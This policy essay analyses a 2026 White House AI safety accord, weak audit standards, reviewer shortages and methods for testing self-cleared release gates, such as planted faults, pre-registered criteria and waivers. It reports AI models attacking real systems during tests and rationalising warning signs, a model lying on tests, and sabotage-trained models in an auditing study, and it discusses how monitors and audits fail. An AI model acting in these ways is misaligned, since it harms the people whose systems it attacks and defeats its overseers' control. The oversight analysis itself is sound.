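President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers it requires of each company: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work as intended, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord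 "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due on 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company can therefore hire its auditor before it has settled the standards against which the auditor will judge it.

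Lawsuits may supply some of the missing penalty. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. If plaintiffs could use a critical audit report in such a case, a company that ignored the report would face a greater legal risk. But the company would also have a reason to give the auditor a narrow task and keep damaging findings out of writing.

### Audits against a weak standard

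An honest audit can certify very little if the standard is weak. An auditor could have confirmed that Grok 4.1 Thinking met xAI's limit on lying, even though the model lied in almost half of its answers on the test. The accord has a similar weakness, because its auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and a monitor designed to catch only the crudest misbehaviour can meet that standard.

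An evaluator can also accept a narrow task and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a broader endorsement, as Desai (2026) describes in *Schellman CEO*. She further objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could, for example, help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assessments, so stricter requirements might bring it business, but the gaps she describes are real.

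One answer is to have an outside body write the standard. Gujarat's plants did not set their own pollution limits, so false reports could be judged against a measure the plants could not change. For AI, a public body or a technical committee could set minimum requirements for tests, safeguards and evidence, and companies could add to them. Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the quality of audits. She welcomes a joint service from AICPA, an accountants' organisation, and AIUC, a certifier. The service combines an established audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This is useful for customers buying such agents, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable.

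Separately written standards can also go out of date quickly, and companies can shape them by supplying most of the experts. Until better standards exist, an auditor can at least say whether the company met its own standard and, separately, whether the auditor thinks meeting it makes the system safe. METR did something similar when it agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but rejected the evidence.

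### A shortage of reviewers

Few people outside AI companies can test the most capable models well, and the companies want to hire many of those who can. Trump raised a similar objection after signing the accord, telling reporters that it is very hard for somebody to come in and get into such complex models. The shortage is also a practical problem for regulators because the EU code makes an exception for developers who cannot find an evaluator, and a developer that offers poor terms may find that nobody suitable applies.

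Better terms would attract more reviewers. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new arrangement than the researchers could use, probably because it paid better than usual. Training people to test AI models would take longer, but a reliable pool of money would give firms a reason to start.

Reviewing companies instead of individual models would also save work. METR thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for judging the risk of misaligned AI than assessments of each model at release. If six companies each released eight models a year, reviewing every release would take 48 reviews a year, while reviewing each company twice a year would take 12. Periodic reviews can also cover models that never go on sale, such as the one that did most of the hacking in July. However, a dangerous model might appear just after a review, so the reviewer would need the right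 to return early if a company crossed an agreed threshold.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have argued for "regulatory markets", in which a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private firms to regulate developers. Developers would have to buy the services of a licensed firm, and the government would oversee those firms. The firms could compete to find better methods, and the government would not need to employ every expert itself.

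Gujarat's experience suggests that licensing reviewers is not enough. Auditors under the old arrangement were qualified and certified, and could be struck off, yet about a third of their passes were false. They competed for business from plants that wanted lenient reports, and nobody routinely checked their work. A licensed market for AI reviewers could fail in the same way if developers could choose the most lenient firm. The government could prevent this by assigning the firms itself, or by checking a large share of their reviews and withdrawing licences from firms that missed obvious faults.

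### Whether outside review makes the team relax

A team may search less carefully for faults if it expects an outsider to find them. Researchers have also not found that external approval boards at software companies reduce failed changes.

Gujarat's plants did the opposite under stricter review. When auditors began to report honestly, the dirtiest plants cut their pollution because they expected a bad report to cost them more than the cleanup. But all the plants had to have an audit, so the experiment compared strict audits with lax ones rather than with no audit. A team might still do less checking when it first gets a reviewer, particularly if it believes the reviewer has taken over responsibility for safety.

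The design of the review can reduce that danger. If the reviewer examines a sample of the company's work without advance notice, the team remains responsible for the rest. The company should also remain liable for harm after a favourable report, so that its managers cannot treat the report as insurance. Letting the reviewer read the team's internal warnings would help too. According to a New York Times investigation that Duball summarises, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face hack. A reviewer with access to those concerns could have asked what managers did about them.

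A textile plant in Surat could lose its electricity after a bad audit report, so its managers had good reason to deal with pollution before the auditor came. Under the White House accord, an AI company that receives a bad report has to answer only to a committee of its own board.

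## Testing whether a gate still constrains, and repairing it

AI companies will probably keep clearing most of their own safety gates for some years, and a board committee or outside auditor may not notice when one of those gates has become a formality. To check, a company can start with records it already has or could easily keep.

### What a company can count

| Measure | Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
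|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews that fail | Dozens of passes and no failures | The team may repair or withdraw bad work before the review |
| Waivers granted and closed | Old waivers stay open, or managers keep renewing them | Staff may close the record without solving the problem, as they did before Challenger's last launch |
| Time from evidence to decision | Approval within minutes of the last result | Some decisions are easy, and a slow one may only have waited in a queue |
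| Decisions reversed | Managers overturn refusals but never approvals | A company that never re-examines its approvals will not reverse any |
| Later incidents among approved work | Incidents that the review should have prevented | The count depends on how hard anyone looks |

Later incidents are the most direct evidence of what a review missed, but they can take a long time to surface. In August 2026, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident like the three it had already disclosed, in which its models had attacked real systems during tests. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other people's systems in January, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February without knowing about it. Anthropic's first search had missed the group of transcripts that included the incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2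 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

The count also depends on how a company classifies what it finds. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because a faulty setup had connected the models to the internet. By September it also blamed the models, which had acted recklessly and explained away signs that their targets were real. A company that files such a case under "configuration error" will not count it against its alignment review.

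### Forty passes in a row

Suppose that one release in ten is unsafe, and that reviewers catch 80 percent of the unsafe ones and never reject a safe one. Then 8 percent of releases (0.1 × 0.8) should fail review, and the chance of 40 passes in a row is about 3.6 percent (0.92⁴⁰). If the reviewers caught only 10 percent of unsafe releases, 1 percent of releases would fail, and the chance of 40 straight passes would be 67 percent. Someone who initially thought these two catch rates equally likely should, after seeing 40 straight passes, be about 95 percent sure that the lower one is correct.

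That conclusion can be badly wrong if the team repairs its work before the review. Suppose it fixes nine in ten unsafe releases, so that only 1 percent of the releases reaching the reviewers are unsafe. The strict gate then fails 0.8 percent of releases and has a 73 percent chance of passing 40 in a row, about the same as the weak gate.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on secret surveillance requests, has had the same problem with its statistics, although it is not a self-cleared gate. Critics have long called it a rubber stamp because it approves nearly everything. In 2025 it approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, according to the Department of Justice (2026). But the government must first submit a draft, and the court changed or refused 39 percent of those. Of 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches, it granted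 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. Walton (2013), then the presiding judge, reported substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters over three months.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts can give a fuller count because it records a denial when the government drops a draft after hearing that the court would not grant it. The office does not count changes the government makes to the application itself, such as adding supporting facts, so even this record leaves out some of the court's influence.

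An AI company could keep a similar record by opening a file on every candidate model at a fixed early point, such as its first full round of safety tests. The file would hold the first results, each later change and the reason for it, and whether the company released, delayed or dropped the model. The file has to be opened automatically at that point, or a team could wait until the model was ready to pass.

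You can't tell from even a complete file whether the reviewers object to the right things. The government might ask the court for more than it needs because it expects the court to cut the request. According to Lawfare, ordinary American courts refused only five of 13,593 wiretap applications from 2008 to 2012. That could mean that judges were lax or that prosecutors prepared their requests well, and finding out which requires knowing which applications were bad.

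### Planting faults on purpose

One way to test a gate is to have someone outside the review insert known defects. The reviewers work without knowing where the defects are, and the organiser counts how many they find.

In the best-known tests, undercover inspectors in 2015 got weapons and fake explosives past security screeners at American airports in 67 of 70 attempts (Fortune, 2015). One inspector set off a metal detector, and the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive on his back. If the attempts were independent, three catches in 70 put the true catch rate below about 12 percent with 95 percent confidence. Zenko writes in *How Not to Red Team* that the inspectors had no specialised training.

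The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had been covertly testing them itself, with much better results. Screeners did better when local TSA staff ran the tests than when a contractor did. Some airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the TSA itself had concluded in 2015 that its pass rates were probably too high. It also found that the TSA did not track whether airports carried out its recommendations.

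Undercover tests repeated in 2017 went better than in 2015 but still poorly, according to a source cited by Good Morning America. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) found that one TSA office had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new repair process since 2015, and that the agency had formally resolved none by September 2018. In some cases the agency took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible.

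Investigators have also tested document review, which is closer to what happens before a model release. *Undercover Tests Show the Institutional Review Board System Is Vulnerable* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO invented a risky medical device and asked three commercial ethics boards to approve a trial of it on people. Two rejected it, and a member of one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third thought it "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously, without checking a false claim that regulators had already cleared the device. That board was overseeing about 300 active studies, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter*. GAO had picked boards with light paperwork, so the approval rate of one in three can't be generalized to all boards.

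Anthropic has tried the equivalent for AI models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and gave them to an auditor along with two harmless ones. The auditor, who does similar work before real releases, had two hours and about 2,100 transcripts from an automated testing agent. He classified all five models correctly, a result that coin flips would produce about 3 percent of the time. The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

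The test was easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and the auditor knew that some of the models were probably bad. In a real review, he would have more reason to accept an innocent explanation. Audits of the same general kind gave no adequate warning about the models that attacked real systems in 2026.

Planted faults are often easier to find than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on AI-written database queries. Checks that relied on an AI judge held back 70 to 90 percent of planted errors of the kinds they targeted, but the whole system held back only 43.7 percent of the model's own wrong answers.

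A test also needs clean items, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every fault. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), a set of checks stopped 64 of 65 defects planted in scientific software. Different AI models, acting as reviewers, rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 clean changes, and the three models that found the most defects also rejected the most clean changes. Many of those objections were about real weaknesses, so not all of them were mistakes.

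For routine release reviews, a company could plant faults in the paperwork, which takes less work than planting them in models. Somebody outside the product team could take old release files, put a score from the wrong model version into some, delete the failed runs from others and leave the rest alone. If the reviewers caught the faults in 16 of 20 altered files, their measured catch rate would be 80 percent, though the true rate could be from about 56 to 94 percent.

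### Fixing the criterion in advance

A reviewer can notice every fault and still approve the release if the team decides which results matter after seeing them. Medical researchers have long had this problem. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to help on any one measure, and a trial tracks ten unrelated measures, the drug has a 22 percent chance of appearing to help on at least one. Trial registration is meant to prevent this by making researchers publicly declare their main measure before they have results.

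*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main measure. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had been registered in advance, and only two (8 percent) found a significant benefit.

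Some rival explanations do not fit the data. The later trials did not compare new drugs with stronger treatments, since the share using a placebo hardly changed (60 and 64 percent). Industry support was common in the later trials, but it would be expected to produce more positive results, not fewer. Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials. Fewer good drugs may have been available, though Kaplan and Irvin doubt this because earlier studies had supported nearly all the treatments.

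The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart disease. If their researchers had been free to choose the main measure afterwards, about half could have reported a success, close to the earlier 57 percent. But registration began for all the trials at about the same time, so nobody can separate its effect from everything else that changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show causation. The 8 percent may also be unusually low. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a later review of 120 very large trials, 33 (28 percent) significantly favoured the treatment on the main measure.

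AI companies could adopt the practice without waiting for better evidence, because it takes little effort. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on capability thresholds while designing a test, before running it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose that companies report which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions beforehand. They also propose reporting how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment. If a criterion is too sensitive to publish, the company could deposit a dated copy with an outside body.

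### Repairs that leave the team in charge

A company can strengthen its gate while keeping the decision in-house. The simplest way is to state beforehand what result would stop the work. The team then can't wait until it has seen the results to decide what counts as bad, which was possible with the Opus 4.6 staff survey because Anthropic had set no pass mark. A criterion set early may be wrong and hold up a harmless model. It becomes a formality if the team sets it where no realistic model would fail, or trains each new version on the test until it passes. A quick check is to apply the criterion to the last few models. If all of them would have passed easily, it probably won't stop the next one.

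If the default is to stop, work waits whenever a test is missing, a reviewer is absent or a dispute is unresolved. This prevents a reversed burden of proof like the one Thiokol's engineers faced the night before Challenger's launch, when they had to show that launching was unsafe. After its models attacked real systems, Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning but kept some high-risk training environments paused until staff could review them by hand, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Stopping by default also delays harmless work. As the queue grows, reviewers come under pressure to approve items in batches without reading them, so the company should also record how long each approval took.

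Objections can get lost before they reach the person who decides, and keeping a written dissent in the file helps prevent this. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published with an internal review and one by METR. According to The Next Web, Claude's published review of the August 2026 risk report disclosed its own conflict of interest and objected that the company had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents. Dissent takes time, can expose its author to retaliation and may later help someone sue the company. It becomes a formality if someone files a mild objection every time and nobody has to respond. It helps to require a written answer before the sign-off and to ask the dissenter for a checkable prediction.

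Waivers need expiry dates because a temporary exception easily becomes permanent. NASA waived its launch constraint for six flights in a row, and the TSA's repair process had no deadlines. When a waiver expires, the company has to fix the problem or withdraw the feature, which can be expensive once customers depend on it, so managers will be tempted to renew waivers automatically. A company can discourage this by requiring someone more senior to sign each renewal and by publishing the number of renewals.

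A published record of rule changes, with reasons, makes it harder for a company to weaken a standard unnoticed. It also gives critics something to use against the company, which may discourage it from correcting mistaken rules. The reasons can turn into stock phrases that would justify any change. The record is much more useful if each entry includes the latest model's pass or fail result under both the old wording and the new.

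### An invented release

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 1 March, and each week of delay costs it 3 million dollars. On 12 January, before testing begins, the safety team files two conditions. The company will not launch if more than 10 of 500 jailbreak attempts (2 percent) obtain dangerous biological help, or if automatic monitoring covers less than 99 percent of the model's actions as an agent. Two of the company's last five models would have failed the first condition, so it is realistic. The team may retest only after changing the safeguards, and must use new prompts.

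On 9 February, 14 of the 500 attempts succeed. A product manager points out that six of the 14 answers contained only textbook material, and that the model would pass if those were excluded, with eight. The manager may be right, but nobody wrote that exclusion down in January, so the launch stays blocked. Engineers improve the filter, and on 23 February only six of 500 new attempts succeed. Without the limit on retests, an unchanged model with a true success rate of 3 percent would have had about a 46 percent chance of passing at least one of five tests.

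A tester then files a dissent, noting that all the prompts were in English and predicting a success rate above 5 percent in other languages. The head of safety has to answer before signing, and orders 200 attempts in four other languages. Seven succeed, or 3.5 percent. The tester's figure was too high, but the problem is real. The January condition did not mention language, so the company could launch. It fixes the filter first, and after the fix two of 200 new attempts succeed. Moving the launch to 22 March costs 9 million dollars.

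Monitoring still covers only 96 percent of the model's work as an agent. The company grants a 30-day waiver, which expires on 21 April. Coverage has reached only 98 percent by then, so the company switches off the agent features for six days until engineers finish extending the monitoring.

Afterwards the company publishes two changes to its rule: future tests will include other languages, and textbook answers will no longer count. It also reports that the language requirement would have stopped a version of this model that the old rule cleared, and that excluding textbook answers would have cleared a version that the old rule stopped. Readers can see that the first change makes the rule stricter and the second makes it looser, and can ask for better evidence for the second.

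The company also plants faults in old release files. Its reviewers find 17 of 20 and wrongly reject one clean file in ten. Over the next two years, 6 of 24 models fail their first review, or 25 percent. If *u* is the share of models that are unsafe when they reach the review, then

0.85*u* + 0.10(1 − *u*) = 0.25, so *u* = 0.20.

That suggests about five unsafe models, of which the first review missed fewer than one. But if the reviewers catch only half of real faults, the same calculation gives nine unsafe models, of which they missed four or five. The company can narrow that range by checking which approved models later caused incidents.

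The chief executive could still have launched on 1 March, but only by signing a waiver with the tester's objection attached and accepting that outsiders might read both after an accident. This might well deter someone who stands to lose $9 million by waiting, but perhaps not someone who stands to lose $200 million.
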